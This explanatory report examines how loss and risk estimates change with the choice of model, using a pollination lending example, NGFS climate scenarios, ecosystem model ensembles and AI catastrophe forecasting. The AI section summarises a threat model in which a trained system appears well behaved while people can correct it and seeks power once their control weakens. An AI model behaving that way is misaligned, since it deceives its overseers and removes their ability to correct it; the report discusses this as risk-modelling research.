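# Reporting how risk estimates change with the model: climate and biodiversity finance, and catastrophic AI risk

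## Why one risk gets different numbers from different models

A risk estimate depends on the model as well as the facts put into it. In climate finance, which studies how climate change and the policies against it affect banks, insurers and investors, analysts often run one set of assumptions through several models and report how much the estimated loss changes. Researchers in biodiversity finance, who ask similar questions about the loss of species and habitats, are beginning to consider doing the same. Forecasts of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) also vary with the model, although in these forecasts the model is often a written argument.

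### A bank, its farms and two models

A hypothetical bank has lent 100 million to farms whose crops need insects to pollinate them. When pollination falls, harvests shrink and some farmers stop repaying, so the bank loses 0.25 million for each percentage point of the fall. The bank wants to know how much it would lose if the surrounding countryside lost a tenth or a fifth of its wild habitat. It needs an ecosystem model, a mathematical description of how species and their environment interact and respond to change, and it has two to choose from.

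In generator A, pollination falls by one percentage point for every 1% of habitat lost. Generator B does the same up to 15% habitat loss. Beyond that, the remaining patches are too far apart for insects to travel between them, and pollination collapses, falling by a total of 60 points at 20% habitat loss.

| Estimated loss, in millions | 10% of habitat lost | 20% of habitat lost |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 2.5 | 5 |
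| Generator B | 2.5 | 15 |
| Difference | 0 | 10 |

Suppose every region on record has lost less than 15% of its habitat. A and B then fit the records equally well, and a bank that compared them at 10% habitat loss would get the same estimate from both. It would miss that their estimates differ beyond the data, in this example by 10 million.

Modellers use the term equifinality when different descriptions of a process lead to the same outcome. Rounsevell, Arneth and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying uncertainties in scenarios and models of socio-ecological systems*, write that equifinality narrows the range of results and may conceal differences in how the models work. They add that simple models fitted to past trends can do well under familiar conditions but become very uncertain far outside them. One remedy they suggest is to check the process inside the model as well as its output. The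 bank might learn more by measuring how far the insects fly than by collecting another decade of harvest totals.

A generator is the model or structured argument that turns assumptions into a loss estimate or a probability. A scenario is the set of assumptions that goes in, such as the habitat loss of 10% or 20% in the example. It is not a forecast, since we can ask what would follow from a 20% loss without believing it will happen. A parameter is a number inside the generator that somebody has to estimate, such as the 0.25 million per point, or the 15% at which B stops being linear. The headline number is the single figure that the bank puts forward in its report, here 5 million or 15 million. An ensemble is a set of generators run on the same question, and its spread is how much their outputs differ.

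Generator sensitivity is how much the headline number changes when an analyst replaces only the generator. In the bank's case, it is zero at 10% habitat loss and 10 million at 20%.

Scenarios contain their own numbers, which are easy to confuse with a model's parameters. Rounsevell and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the number depends on the scenario's story. The 20% habitat loss might represent a story about weak planning law, and a story about strict planning law would have a smaller figure. B's 15% threshold is a claim about insects, so it stays the same in both stories.

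### Changing the model and nothing else

A short formula keeps these pieces apart:

Y = F_m(x, θ, s)

Y is the headline number, and m is the model that produced it. The starting conditions, x, include the size of the loan book and the present state of the habitat. θ (theta) is the set of parameters, and s is the scenario. In *How certain can we be about NGFS Climate Scenarios?*, Pui, Werner and colleagues (2026) use a fuller version for the climate scenarios that a network of central banks publishes. They isolate each source of difference by varying one dimension at a time.

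The bank can do the same. If it keeps generator A and raises s from 10% to 20% habitat loss, its estimate rises by 2.5 million. With generator B, the same change adds 12.5 million. If it changes only the generator, m, the estimate moves by 10 million when s is 20% and does not move when s is 10%. The effect of the choice of model therefore depends on the scenario, and an analyst who compared the generators only at 10% would accurately report a sensitivity of zero.

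Estimates also change from one vintage, or dated release of a scenario set or forecast, to the next. Suppose next year's vintage of the bank's exercise still uses generator A but makes two corrections. The first corrects the size of the loan book to 110 million, which raises the estimate at 20% habitat loss from 5 to 5.5 million. Then new field data raise the estimated fall in pollination from 1 to 1.2 points for each percent of habitat lost, which brings the estimate to 6.6 million. In the terms of Pui and colleagues, the first increase of 0.5 million comes from revised initial conditions and the further 1.1 million from recalibration. Someone who saw only the 5 and 6.6 million estimates might conclude that the farms had become riskier, even though the farms themselves had not changed.

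The bank cannot change the model with literally "everything else fixed", because each model has its own parameters, which is why θ carries the model's label in the formula of Pui and colleagues. Generator B needs a threshold and a depth of collapse, which A does not have. The bank can hold fixed only the scenario, the starting conditions, the vintage and any parameters the generators share, such as the 0.25 million per point. The 10 million gap therefore reflects both B's shape and the values its makers chose. If they had set the collapse at 40 points instead of 60, the gap would have been 5 million.

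### Structure, parameters and chance

Uncertainty about parameters is the more familiar kind and the easier one to report. Suppose the field data place A's slope between 0.9 and 1.1 points of pollination for each percent of habitat. At 20% habitat loss, the bank's estimate then runs from 4.5 to 5.5 million, far below 15 million. To reach 15 million, A would need a slope of 3, but that would mean a loss of 7.5 million at 10% habitat loss, which the records rule out. No slope that fits the data will make A match B. Uncertainty about the form of the model, rather than the values of its parameters, is called structural uncertainty.

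A choice between two models can be turned into a parameter of a single model. A generator C with an adjustable threshold would reproduce B if the threshold were set at 15% habitat loss, and A if it were set above any loss that could occur. The records stop short of 15%, so they can rule out only thresholds within the range they cover. At 20% habitat loss, a range from C that reflects this uncertainty would include both 5 and 15 million.

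But a model can include the threshold only if somebody has thought of it. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that whatever a model leaves out does not widen its error bars, because it does not appear in the calculation. His example is the bank risk models used before 2008, which never produced a scenario in which mortgage pools failed together in many places, so their margins of error did not account for it. Similarly, comparing models can expose structural disagreements only among models that exist. If a new disease could wipe out the insects whatever happens to their habitat, the spread between A, B and C would not reflect that risk, because none of them includes it. Fauriat treats uncertainty about whether a model has the right variables and categories as a third kind of uncertainty.

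Uncertainty can also be classified by its source, either randomness or ignorance. A cold spring keeps insects from flying, so the bank's losses would vary from year to year even if A were exactly right. Philosophers call this kind of uncertainty aleatory, and they call uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic, as *It's all in your head* (2026) explains. Which kind an uncertainty counts as depends on the analysis. A coin toss normally counts as random, but someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict it better than chance, an example from *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025). Similarly, a good seasonal forecaster might predict a cold spring better than the bank could.

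The bank does not know whether the countryside follows A or B. Twenty years of records would show good and bad seasons, but they would not show a countryside that follows A in some years and B in others. The bank may still put a probability on B, say 30%. *It's all in your head* defends this use of probability to express a degree of belief, whether the doubt comes from chance or from missing knowledge. But the 30% is not a frequency, so it does not mean that the collapse will happen in three years out of ten.

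### Models of how AI could cause a catastrophe

With AI the headline number is usually a probability, for example that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Views on it lie far apart: in survey data that Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analyses, the middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers run from 0% to 70%. Behind such an answer stands a world model, meaning here an account of how AI development, institutions and events interact, from which a risk estimate follows. (In machine learning the phrase more often means an AI system's own learned picture of its surroundings, which is a different thing.)

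A threat model is narrower than a world model and describes one route from an AI capability or behaviour to a harm. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah divides a threat model into a development model, which explains how powerful AI comes about, and a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to catastrophe. *Threat Model Literature Review* applies this division to a scenario by Ajeya Cotra. In the development model, companies race to train a powerful system on human feedback and take only basic precautions. In the risk model, the system learns to appear well behaved while people can still correct it, and seeks power once their control weakens. A world model must also cover, for instance, how governments respond and whether several threats interact.

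World models can differ in how they expect a catastrophe to happen. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, a sudden and overwhelming event caused by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms build up until they pass critical thresholds. A year of AI-assisted fraud and disinformation is part of the path to catastrophe on the accumulative account, but on the decisive account it may reveal little about whether a superintelligent system will one day act against people. As with the bank's two generators, a record without a catastrophe is compatible with both accounts.

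The shape of a model can change a probability even when the parameters stay the same. Suppose three independent events each have a probability of 50%. If a catastrophe requires all three, its probability is 12.5%, but if any one of them is enough, it is 87.5%. Only the rule that joins the events has changed, so this is a purer case of varying m than the pollination example. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call the choices made before anyone estimates a parameter the architecture of a risk model. Assuming independence is one of these choices. If the three events always happen together or not at all, both rules give 50%. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current AI risk models assume independence and rarely have grounds for it, since an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others.

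A comparison also needs every generator to estimate the same Y, and sources on AI risk can define Y differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption can cause the loss by itself. Two forecasters who follow these descriptions may be estimating different events, in which case the difference between their numbers is not generator sensitivity.

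Some AI researchers already want to borrow from climate science. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, note that both the structure of the scenarios and the values of key parameters are in dispute in catastrophic AI risk. They suggest keeping several models with different assumptions and comparing the results, but acknowledge that it is an obstacle that the catastrophes have not occurred. The bank could make real progress with outcome data, meaning observations of the quantity its generators predict. Data from a single region that had lost a fifth of its habitat would be strong evidence for A or for B. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable data, and their work is meant to help the world avoid the events that would provide it. Can the practice of varying m, which grew up around models of climate and the economy, carry over to AI risk?

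## How climate finance reports differences between models

Much of climate finance uses one set of scenarios, published since 2020 by the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors. Companies and government departments now use them too. The NGFS runs its long-term scenarios through three models and publishes each model's results, so users can see how much an estimate depends on the model.

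### Seven scenarios and three models

Phase V, the latest release of the NGFS long-term scenarios, came out in November 2024. *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025) describes its seven climate policy scenarios. In Current Policies, governments carry out only the policies they have already adopted. In Net Zero 2050, the world cuts net emissions to zero by mid-century. In Delayed Transition, governments add no new policies until 2030, then act strongly enough to keep warming below 2°C. All seven assume the same population and economic growth, with 9.5 billion people in 2050 and a world economy that grows from $112 trillion in 2015 to $281 trillion.

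An integrated assessment model links the economy, energy, land use and climate in one system of equations. The three that the NGFS uses differ in how they model decisions. REMIND-MAgPIE finds the path that maximizes welfare, while MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM finds the cheapest energy system. Both assume perfect foresight, so investors in 2025 know the carbon price of 2045 and build accordingly. In GCAM, investors look only a short way ahead, and a formula divides the market among technologies by their relative costs, so a more expensive technology keeps some market share.

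Ju and colleagues say they used three models because of structural uncertainty. But the models also differ in their parameters, as the bank's two pollination models did. For example, a coal power plant in 2050 costs at least $2,551 per kilowatt in REMIND-MAgPIE and at most $1,494 in MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM. In *An input–output sensitivity analysis of climate–economy integrated assessment models*, Tang and Pianosi compared the three models' projections of technology costs and of the amount of carbon removed or captured. The projections differed even with the same policy ambition, temperature target, and social and economic inputs.

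### From a carbon price to a loan default

Differences between models can affect a bank's loan book through the carbon price. Modellers usually set a limit on emissions and use the model to calculate the price needed to meet it, which equals the cost of avoiding the last tonne. At a price of $100 per tonne, for example, a coal plant that emits one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour pays an extra $100 for each megawatt-hour and loses part of its market to cleaner plants. In a model with cheaper alternatives to coal, a lower price would meet the same limit.

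The NGFS then estimates GDP by feeding each country's energy use and carbon revenue into NiGEM, a model of the world's national economies. In NiGEM, changes in the energy available to firms alter their productivity. In orderly scenarios such as Net Zero 2050, governments invest half of the carbon revenue and repay debt with the other half. In the other scenarios, they use it to cut taxes. For Delayed Transition, the modellers also raise the return that investors demand by one percentage point in 2031 and 2032 to represent a loss of business confidence. The headline result is the percentage difference between GDP in the scenario and GDP in a baseline without climate effects.

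To get from there to defaults, a bank needs a credit model. In a common one, which the economist Robert Merton devised, a company defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts when the debts fall due. If they fall due in a year and the assets have no expected growth, the probability of default is

PD = N(−[ln(V/D) − σ²/2] / σ)

V is the value of the company's assets, D is its debt, and σ (sigma) is the volatility of the assets, or how much their value tends to vary over a year. N is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the company's distance from default into a probability.

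Suppose a power company has assets of 100 million, debts of 70 million and a volatility of 20%. Its probability of default is 4.6%. If the carbon price cuts the value of its assets by a tenth, that probability rises to 12.4%. If the company had only 30 million of debt, its probability of default would stay close to zero after the same loss. The same disagreement between models about asset values can therefore change the estimated risk of one loan much more than that of another.

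### The same transition in two frameworks

In May 2025 the NGFS added short-term scenarios, which cover five years. The main team built them with GEM-E3, a model of 50 industries in 46 countries and regions, and EIRIN, which supplies inflation and interest rates. A third model, CLIMACRED, turns their results into default probabilities and borrowing costs, and the borrowing costs go back into GEM-E3 for a second run.

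Most NGFS members did not know these models, so the network asked a second team to run some of the same scenarios through NiGEM. *Two Lenses on Climate Risk* (Baccianti, Champey and colleagues, 2026), which the NGFS published but did not endorse, reports the results. Two of the scenarios concern climate policy. In Highway to Paris, the carbon price rises gradually and businesses can anticipate it. In Sudden Wake-Up Call, it jumps without warning in 2027.

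| Effect, compared with the baseline | GEM-E3 with EIRIN | NiGEM |
|---|---|---|
| Highway to Paris: GDP in Asia | Larger loss than in North America | Little effect |
| Highway to Paris: GDP in North America | Moderate loss | Loss of nearly 1% in 2030 |
| Highway to Paris: GDP in Europe | Some gain | Small loss |
| Sudden Wake-Up Call: GDP in Asia | Abrupt fall of about 1.7% | Gradual fall |
| Sudden Wake-Up Call: inflation in North America | Up to 6 points higher, back to baseline within two years | Gradual rise of about 2 points |

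In Highway to Paris, changing the framework reverses the sign of the European result and changes which region loses most. A world average could hide both differences, but they would matter to a bank that lends mainly in Europe or Asia.

The two frameworks also differ on whether announcing the transition in advance reduces the economic damage. In NiGEM, GDP falls quickly and markedly under the announced transition, and more mildly and slowly under the sudden one. In GEM-E3 and EIRIN, the damage is greater and comes sooner under the sudden transition.

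Baccianti and colleagues trace much of this to expectations. They ran NiGEM with rational expectations, under which people act on everything the model implies about the future. Firms that learn the carbon price will rise in 2030 can cut back immediately, so the costs of an announced transition arrive early. If the price jumps without warning, NiGEM's slow-moving prices and demand delay the effects. Firms in GEM-E3 do not look ahead, and people in EIRIN form their expectations from the past, so an announcement changes little for them and a sudden increase affects them when it happens.

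The second team checked this explanation by changing one assumption in NiGEM. When they gave it adaptive expectations, which people form from past experience, its GDP results moved closer to GEM-E3's. This is better evidence about the cause than the original comparison, in which the two models differed in dozens of ways.

Expectations explain only part of the gap. In GEM-E3, carbon revenue pays for research into renewable energy, whereas in NiGEM it pays for government investment. GEM-E3 also calculates all the investment required for the transition, while NiGEM includes only what the carbon revenue can fund. Exports fall more in GEM-E3, and imports fall more in NiGEM. The teams could not apply exactly the same shocks because the two models have different inputs.

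The models' inflation results can be compared, at least roughly, with real events. Companies in EIRIN set prices by adding a margin to their costs, which include the carbon tax, so a jump in the tax raises prices directly. Prices in NiGEM also depend on import costs and the economy's spare capacity. Baccianti and colleagues point to the energy shock in the euro area, where inflation rose from 0.9% in January 2021 to 10.6% in October 2022 and was below 3% a year later. The steep rise and fall look more like EIRIN's results than NiGEM's. But that shock had several causes unrelated to climate policy, and NiGEM has produced steep inflation in other studies of oil and gas prices, so the episode is weak evidence for preferring EIRIN.

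In a third scenario, Disasters and Policy Stagnation, extreme weather strikes in 2026 and 2027. GDP falls further and recovers faster in GEM-E3 than in NiGEM, where the largest losses come two years after the shock. GEM-E3 includes the links between industries, so a flooded factory also hurts its customers. NiGEM has a single sector and leaves out these indirect losses.

### Company values and default probabilities

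Model choice can matter even more for a single company than for a region. Tang, Cervenka and colleagues put 3,419 power companies through the same stress test with eleven climate scenarios in *Impact of climate scenario choices on climate financial risk assessment*. The scenarios came from four providers and included results from the NGFS's three models. The target was warming below 2°C in some scenarios and net zero emissions by 2050 in others.

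In the test, a policy shock in 2030 forces each company away from its existing path and towards the scenario's path. The test uses the new output, prices and costs to calculate the company's profits, and then their present value. A Merton model then gives the probability of default. Tang and colleagues kept all the test's other assumptions constant, although the baselines also differed somewhat between scenario providers.

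The scenarios produced similar rankings of companies. Between any two scenarios with the same target, the changes in company value had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.96. Wind and solar companies gained value in every scenario, and most coal, oil and gas companies lost value. But nearly all hydroelectric and nuclear companies gained in some scenarios and lost in others with the same target, because the underlying models differ in how much of these technologies they project the world will build. The stress test may magnify these differences. It deducts profits from companies whose building plans fall short of the scenario, so a small difference between scenarios can turn a gain into a loss.

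Tang and colleagues also report gaps of 4 to 8 million dollars in company value between pairs of scenarios, but these figures appear to be a mistake. They come from a Wilcoxon test, whose statistic is a sum of ranks and cannot be an amount of money. The changes of sign are better evidence that the choice of model matters.

As in the pollination example, how much the results varied between models depended on the scenario. For wind, solar, oil and gas companies, they varied less under the net zero target than under the looser one. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because a smaller carbon budget leaves fewer ways of staying within it.

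Default probabilities varied less than company values did. When a company's probability of default rose in some scenarios and fell in others, the changes were usually small, and Tang and colleagues judge that scenario choice has an immaterial effect on credit risk overall. Exceptions included companies whose probability of default rose a lot in one scenario and fell slightly in another. One reason for the greater agreement is that the test values each technology separately but calculates default for the company as a whole, so gains on a wind farm can offset losses on a coal plant. Another may be that, under the Merton formula, companies with little debt have a probability of default near zero in every scenario.

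This is only partly reassuring for a lender, because the test used a single credit model. That model assumes a fixed volatility and a normal distribution, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that it represents extreme losses poorly. A different credit model might have produced a wider spread from the same company values.

### Changes from one release to the next

NGFS results also change from one vintage to the next, even for the same scenario and model. Pui and colleagues measured the effect of vintage on 254 variables, such as steel production and investment in solar power. They compared four vintages (Phases II to V), five scenarios and the three integrated assessment models. They left out Phase I because many of its scenarios and definitions did not match the later ones.

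Their reference case, from which they change one element at a time, is Net Zero 2050 in the Phase V version of REMIND-MAgPIE.

They measure revisions to the starting data as the difference between the highest and lowest values that the vintages give for 2020. To isolate recalibration, they rescale all the paths to start from the same value in 2020 and measure how far they move apart afterwards. They rescale the paths in the same way when they compare scenarios or models. The distance over the full period is

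D = √Σₜ(maxₜ − minₜ)²

where maxₜ and minₜ are the highest and lowest values in year t, and the sum runs over every fifth year to 2050. If the paths were 3 units apart in 2025, 4 units apart in 2030 and together in every other year, D would be 5. For the short horizon, Pui and colleagues use only the gap in 2025.

| Share of variables for which... | 2020–2025 | 2020–2050 |
|---|---|---|
| starting data outweigh the scenario | Nearly 80% | 23% |
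| starting data outweigh the model | About 40% | 13% |
| recalibration outweighs the scenario | 85–90% | About half |
| recalibration outweighs the model | About half | About a third |

The shares for scenarios over five years are high partly because policies that will differ greatly by 2050 have hardly begun to differ by 2025. Almost any revision looks large compared with such small differences. Over five years, recalibration also moved about half of the variables further than a change of model did, and revisions to the starting data can add to this. The method probably favours this result a little, because the range across four vintages will tend to be wider than the range across three models, even if both vary equally. Still, successive releases can clearly move results as much as a change of model.

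For steel, for example, world production in 2020 was about 1.7 billion tonnes in Phase II and nearly 2 billion in Phase IV, then fell again in Phase V, so the revisions for that year did not converge. Production in Phase V starts slightly below Phase IV but is more than 20% above it in 2050. Up to 2025, the spread from recalibration is 18.9 times the spread between scenarios and 2.75 times the spread between models. Over the full period to 2050, these ratios fall to 1.44 and 1.17.

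Carbon prices and total emissions have steadier paths because the scenarios' policy targets constrain them. But a bank with loans to steelmakers needs the steel figures, which are less stable.

Pui and colleagues cannot say what caused each revision. They note that the name REMIND has covered several versions of the model, including 3.2 and 4.1, so some of what they count as recalibration may be a change in the model's structure. They write that analysts often present a single path from a single vintage in climate stress tests, and they recommend that users compare results across vintages and add bands that show the observed spread. The NGFS publishes the differences between its models, but people who read a bank's results do not always see them.

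### The damage function in Phase V

The carbon price captures the cost of climate policy. The NGFS estimates most of the cost of warming itself with a damage function, a formula that turns a rise in temperature into a loss of GDP. Phase I used three damage functions. From Phase II the NGFS used only one, by Matthias Kalkuhl and Leonie Wenz. Ju and colleagues explain that it did so because the results were already very uncertain for other reasons. Users could still compare three integrated assessment models, but they could no longer compare damage functions.

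Researchers estimate this kind of damage function from past weather and economic output, so it leaves out sea-level rise and extremes beyond past experience. The results also depend heavily on how long the damage lasts, which Ju and colleagues call unresolved. For example, if heat reduces output by 0.5% every year and the economy fully recovers each time, output after 25 years is 0.5% lower than it would have been, but if the economy never recovers, the losses accumulate to about 12%.

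For Phase V, the NGFS switched to a damage function from a paper that Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published in *Nature* in 2024. Their central estimate was that past emissions and economic inertia would make world income 19% lower within 26 years than it would be without climate change (likely range 11% to 29%). The losses from warming in the NGFS scenarios rose to a multiple of those in Phase IV, mainly because of the new damage function. The climate outlook had not worsened nearly as much.

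In 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. One found that the results depended heavily on faulty economic data from Uzbekistan. Excluding that country reduced the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. The other argued that the paper understated its uncertainty by treating neighbouring regions as too independent of one another.

The NGFS responded in November 2025 with a notice to readers, which Ju and colleagues reproduce. In it, the NGFS told users to take the debate into account and listed the affected results, which include all of NiGEM's estimates of physical damage in the Phase V long-term scenarios. Earlier phases, the short-term scenarios and results that exclude these damages were unaffected.

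*Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025. With corrected data and a method that allowed for links between regions, the researchers' central mid-century estimate fell only from 19% to 17%, but the range widened to 6–31%. Phase V was still the NGFS's latest long-term release when Pui and colleagues published their study in July 2026, and its publications page listed no replacement by late October.

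Having three integrated assessment models did not protect users from this problem, because all the damage estimates relied on the same damage function. If the NGFS had kept several damage functions, as in Phase I, users would have seen before the retraction how much the estimated losses depended on the choice of function.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Ju and colleagues describe the scenarios as a way to explore how the economy and the financial system might develop under different policies and levels of warming. They tell users to read the carbon prices as a sign of how strict a policy is, not as a prediction of market prices. The NGFS does not say how likely Net Zero 2050 or Current Policies is, and it publishes the three models' results side by side without saying which is most likely to be right.

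A loss estimate from these scenarios therefore depends on both the policies and the model. The true loss may fall outside the range of results, and the NGFS warns that the damage could be worse than in any of its scenarios, for example if the climate passes a tipping point. A bank can use the estimates to look for weaknesses in its loan book without deciding which future to expect, but someone who gives a single probability of an AI catastrophe has to judge how likely each possible course of events is.

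## How far ecosystem models disagree, and what biodiversity finance reports

A bank estimating what it could lose from the decline of nature needs an ecosystem model as well as the economic and credit models it would use for climate risk. There are many ecosystem models, and their predictions can differ even on whether a population will grow or shrink. Ecologists regularly publish comparisons of these models, but central banks have barely begun to use those comparisons.

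### From lost habitat to a loan loss

Ecosystem services are the benefits people get from nature, such as pollination, clean water and fish. A financial estimate usually follows a chain from a change in habitat or the ocean to a change in an ecosystem service, then to the output of industries that rely on that service, and finally to losses for lenders and investors. For the bank with the farm loans, the ecosystem model covers only the step from habitat to pollination, which is where generators A and B differed.

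The NGFS's *Summary Note on the Improvement of Modelling Tools for Nature-related Financial Risk* (2026) describes a study by Justin Johnson and colleagues that estimates how a decline in ecosystem services would affect GDP. They used one model to estimate how economic growth would expand cropland, pasture and managed forest, and two others, InVEST and DBEM, to estimate the effect on six ecosystem services. They then fed the decline in those services into a model of the economy. Replacing InVEST or DBEM and keeping everything else the same would show how much the GDP estimate depends on the ecosystem model.

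The later steps can shrink or enlarge a difference between ecosystem models. Even a large error about wild insects may cost the bank little if farmers can rent honeybee hives. Heavy debts can magnify a small error, as they do with carbon prices.

Many analysts calculate the economic step with input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The NGFS notes that traditional tables scale every effect in proportion to the shock and contain no tipping points, so a collapse like the one in generator B would have to come from the ecosystem model. It adds that analysts will underestimate losses if they assume industries can easily replace what nature provides, and overestimate them if they ignore substitutes altogether.

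### Equations for species, land and oceans

Ecologists often describe how species affect one another with the generalised Lotka-Volterra equation. Vollert, Drovandi and Adams (2023), in *Unlocking ensemble ecosystem modelling for large and complex networks*, use it in this form:

dnᵢ/dt = nᵢ (rᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ nⱼ)

The left side is how fast the population of species i changes. It equals the present population, nᵢ, multiplied by the growth rate per individual, which is in brackets. That rate starts from rᵢ, the species' own growth rate, and every other species raises or lowers it. αᵢⱼ (alpha) is the effect of one individual of species j on the growth rate of species i. The sum also includes the effect of species i on itself, which is usually negative because its members compete for food and space.

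Suppose a prey species would grow by 0.5 per week on its own, and each predator lowers that rate by 0.004. Ignoring crowding, the prey still grows by 0.1 per week with 100 predators but shrinks by 0.1 per week with 150. Two species compete if the α values between them are both negative, and help each other if both are positive, as bees and wild flowers do. If one value is positive and the other negative, one species eats the other.

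Global biodiversity models cover many more species and usually leave out who eats whom. Researchers use maps of land use and climate to estimate how many species an area can support or how much of an ecosystem service it provides. Some models use the species–area relationship, S = cAᶻ, where S is the number of species, A is the area of habitat, and c and z are constants from field surveys. With z at 0.25, losing a fifth of the habitat eventually removes about 5% of the species, and losing half removes 16%. The curve is smooth, so it has no threshold like the one in generator B. *Global trends and scenarios for terrestrial biodiversity and ecosystem services* (Pereira, Martins and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 models of biodiversity and ecosystem services to make projections to 2050 under three scenarios.

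Marine ecosystem models take water temperature and some measure of plankton from a climate model and calculate how much animal life the ocean can support. Warmer water makes fish burn more energy, and less plankton means less food. *Next-generation ensemble projections reveal higher climate risks for marine ecosystems* (Tittensor, Novaglio and colleagues, 2021) compares nine global models that represent these effects in very different ways. One of them, BOATS, sorts commercially fished animals by body size. DBEM, which Johnson and colleagues also used, maps where each of 956 exploited species could live. EcoOcean follows feeding among 51 groups of organisms, from bacteria to whales.

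### Hundreds of fits to one record

The bank's two generators fitted the same records and then diverged. *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models also diverge after fitting the same data on real organisms. It used data on 110 miniature ecosystems selected from an earlier experiment, each with three to five species of single-celled water animals. Researchers had kept the animals together for 19 days and counted them daily on video.

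They fitted the Lotka-Volterra equation to every ecosystem. Three species require 15 parameters: three growth rates, nine effects of species on one another and on themselves, and three starting populations. Five species require 35. They started the fitting procedure from many different points and kept the best 10% of the results, until they had 500 parameter sets for each ecosystem. They chose to stop at 500, so this is not the total number of sets that would fit. They also selected fits by rank rather than by a fixed standard, but the fits they kept looked equally good when plotted against the data.

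Next, they simulated conservation measures that each suppressed one species, such as controlling an invasive predator. For each of the 500 fits, they ran the ecosystem three days beyond the record, with and without the measure, and noted whether the measure made each of the other species more or less abundant. They called a prediction unambiguous if at least 85% of the fits gave the same direction. If 300 fits gave an increase and 200 a decrease, for example, the prediction was ambiguous. For 91% of the simulated measures, all the predictions for the other species were ambiguous, though the fits mostly agreed on the effect on the targeted species.

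This happens because the α values vary between fits, which clearly identified how two species were related in fewer than 1% of cases. Suppose species 1 eats species 2 in one fit, and species 2 eats species 1 in another. Removing species 1 protects species 2 in the first fit and starves it in the second, although both fits match the same 19 days of data.

Short forecasts were also poor. The team refitted the equation to the first 18 days and predicted day 19, the last day. None of the 50 best fits for each ecosystem came within 25% of the true number for every species. Predicting no change in any population from day 18 to day 19 did about as well as the fitted models, with a slightly lower median error.

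All 500 fits use one equation, so by the definitions used for the bank they differ in parameters, not structure. But changing a parameter's sign turns a competitor into a predator, so in practice the fits describe different food webs. Analysts often test sensitivity by taking the best fit and moving each parameter up or down a little. Lubiana Botelho and colleagues point out that such a test never reaches the very different parameter sets that fit equally well.

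Two fisheries scientists, Woodstock and Harris (2025), object to that paper's title in *Ecosystem Models Can Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*. They argue that the equation is too simple because it makes predators eat in proportion to the number of prey, whereas real predators get full and real prey hide. They add that more realistic models have passed formal reviews and already help set catch limits, for instance for small fish that larger species eat along the US Atlantic coast.

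In *Calibrated Ecosystem Models Cannot Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes-Smith and colleagues (2025) reply that they also tried a more nonlinear equation, a penalty for overfitting, another way of selecting models and another measure of fit, and that none of these helped. They accept that the equation may have misrepresented the ecosystems and do not claim that all ecosystem models are unreliable.

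The experiment supports a narrower claim than the title of the 2024 paper. It shows that a good fit is weak evidence that a model will correctly predict the effect of an intervention, even when the data include every species present. The fisheries examples show that some models are still useful for particular decisions. A bank's question may also be easier to answer than a conservation manager's, because the bank cares more about total pollination than about each bee species. A total can be steadier than its parts if one species increases as another declines, but the experiment did not test predictions of totals.

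### Models selected for stability

Most ecosystems have no daily counts to fit a model to. Ensemble ecosystem modelling, which Baker and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the missing data with an assumption that all the species can live together indefinitely. A computer draws growth rates and interaction strengths at random from plausible ranges. It then finds the equilibrium, the set of populations at which nothing changes, by setting the bracket in the Lotka-Volterra equation to zero for every species. It keeps the draw only if all these populations are above zero and would recover from a small disturbance. It repeats this until it has enough models.

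To see how the test works, suppose two competing species each have a growth rate of 1, and each unit of population lowers its own species' growth rate by 1 and the other's by 0.5. The equilibrium is two-thirds of a unit of each, and the populations return to it after a small disturbance, so the computer keeps the model. If each unit instead lowers the other species' growth rate by 2, the equilibrium is one-third of a unit of each. But now each species holds back the other more than itself, so a small lead for one grows until the other dies out, and the computer rejects the model.

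Few random draws pass the test in a large ecosystem. Vollert and colleagues cite a study of 15 species in which fewer than one in a million did. They devised a faster search that starts with draws that fail and gradually adjusts them towards passing. It cut the time for one ecosystem from 108 days to 6 hours and gave equivalent results.

The same team later questioned the assumption itself, because many ecosystems that need protection are already changing and may have no equilibrium to return to. *Ecosystem knowledge should replace coexistence and stability assumptions in ecological network modelling* (Vollert, Drovandi and Adams, 2024) compares the usual rule with three others that use experts' knowledge of how large populations can be and how fast they can change. The example is a model of semi-arid Australia with eight species or groups of species. The team simulated removing half of the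 dingoes and compared the number of small vertebrates 35 days later with the number in a simulation that left the dingoes alone.

| Rule for keeping a model | Share of models that predict fewer small vertebrates |
|---|---|
| All species coexist at a stable equilibrium | 92% |
| The same, with equilibrium populations within experts' limits | 55% |
| Populations stay within experts' limits during an observation period | 64% |
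| The same, with a limit on how fast populations change | 66% |

A manager using the usual rule would see nearly all the models agree, but under any of the other rules the direction of the effect is uncertain. The 92% is calculated only from models that passed a filter, so it is not the probability that small vertebrates will decline.

The largest change comes from keeping the usual rule, including its stability requirement, and adding limits on population size. This suggests that the 92% depended less on requiring stability than on including models with implausible populations. More direct evidence about stability comes from the models that met the third or fourth rule. About half of them would have failed the coexistence test, although their populations behaved reasonably over the observation period.

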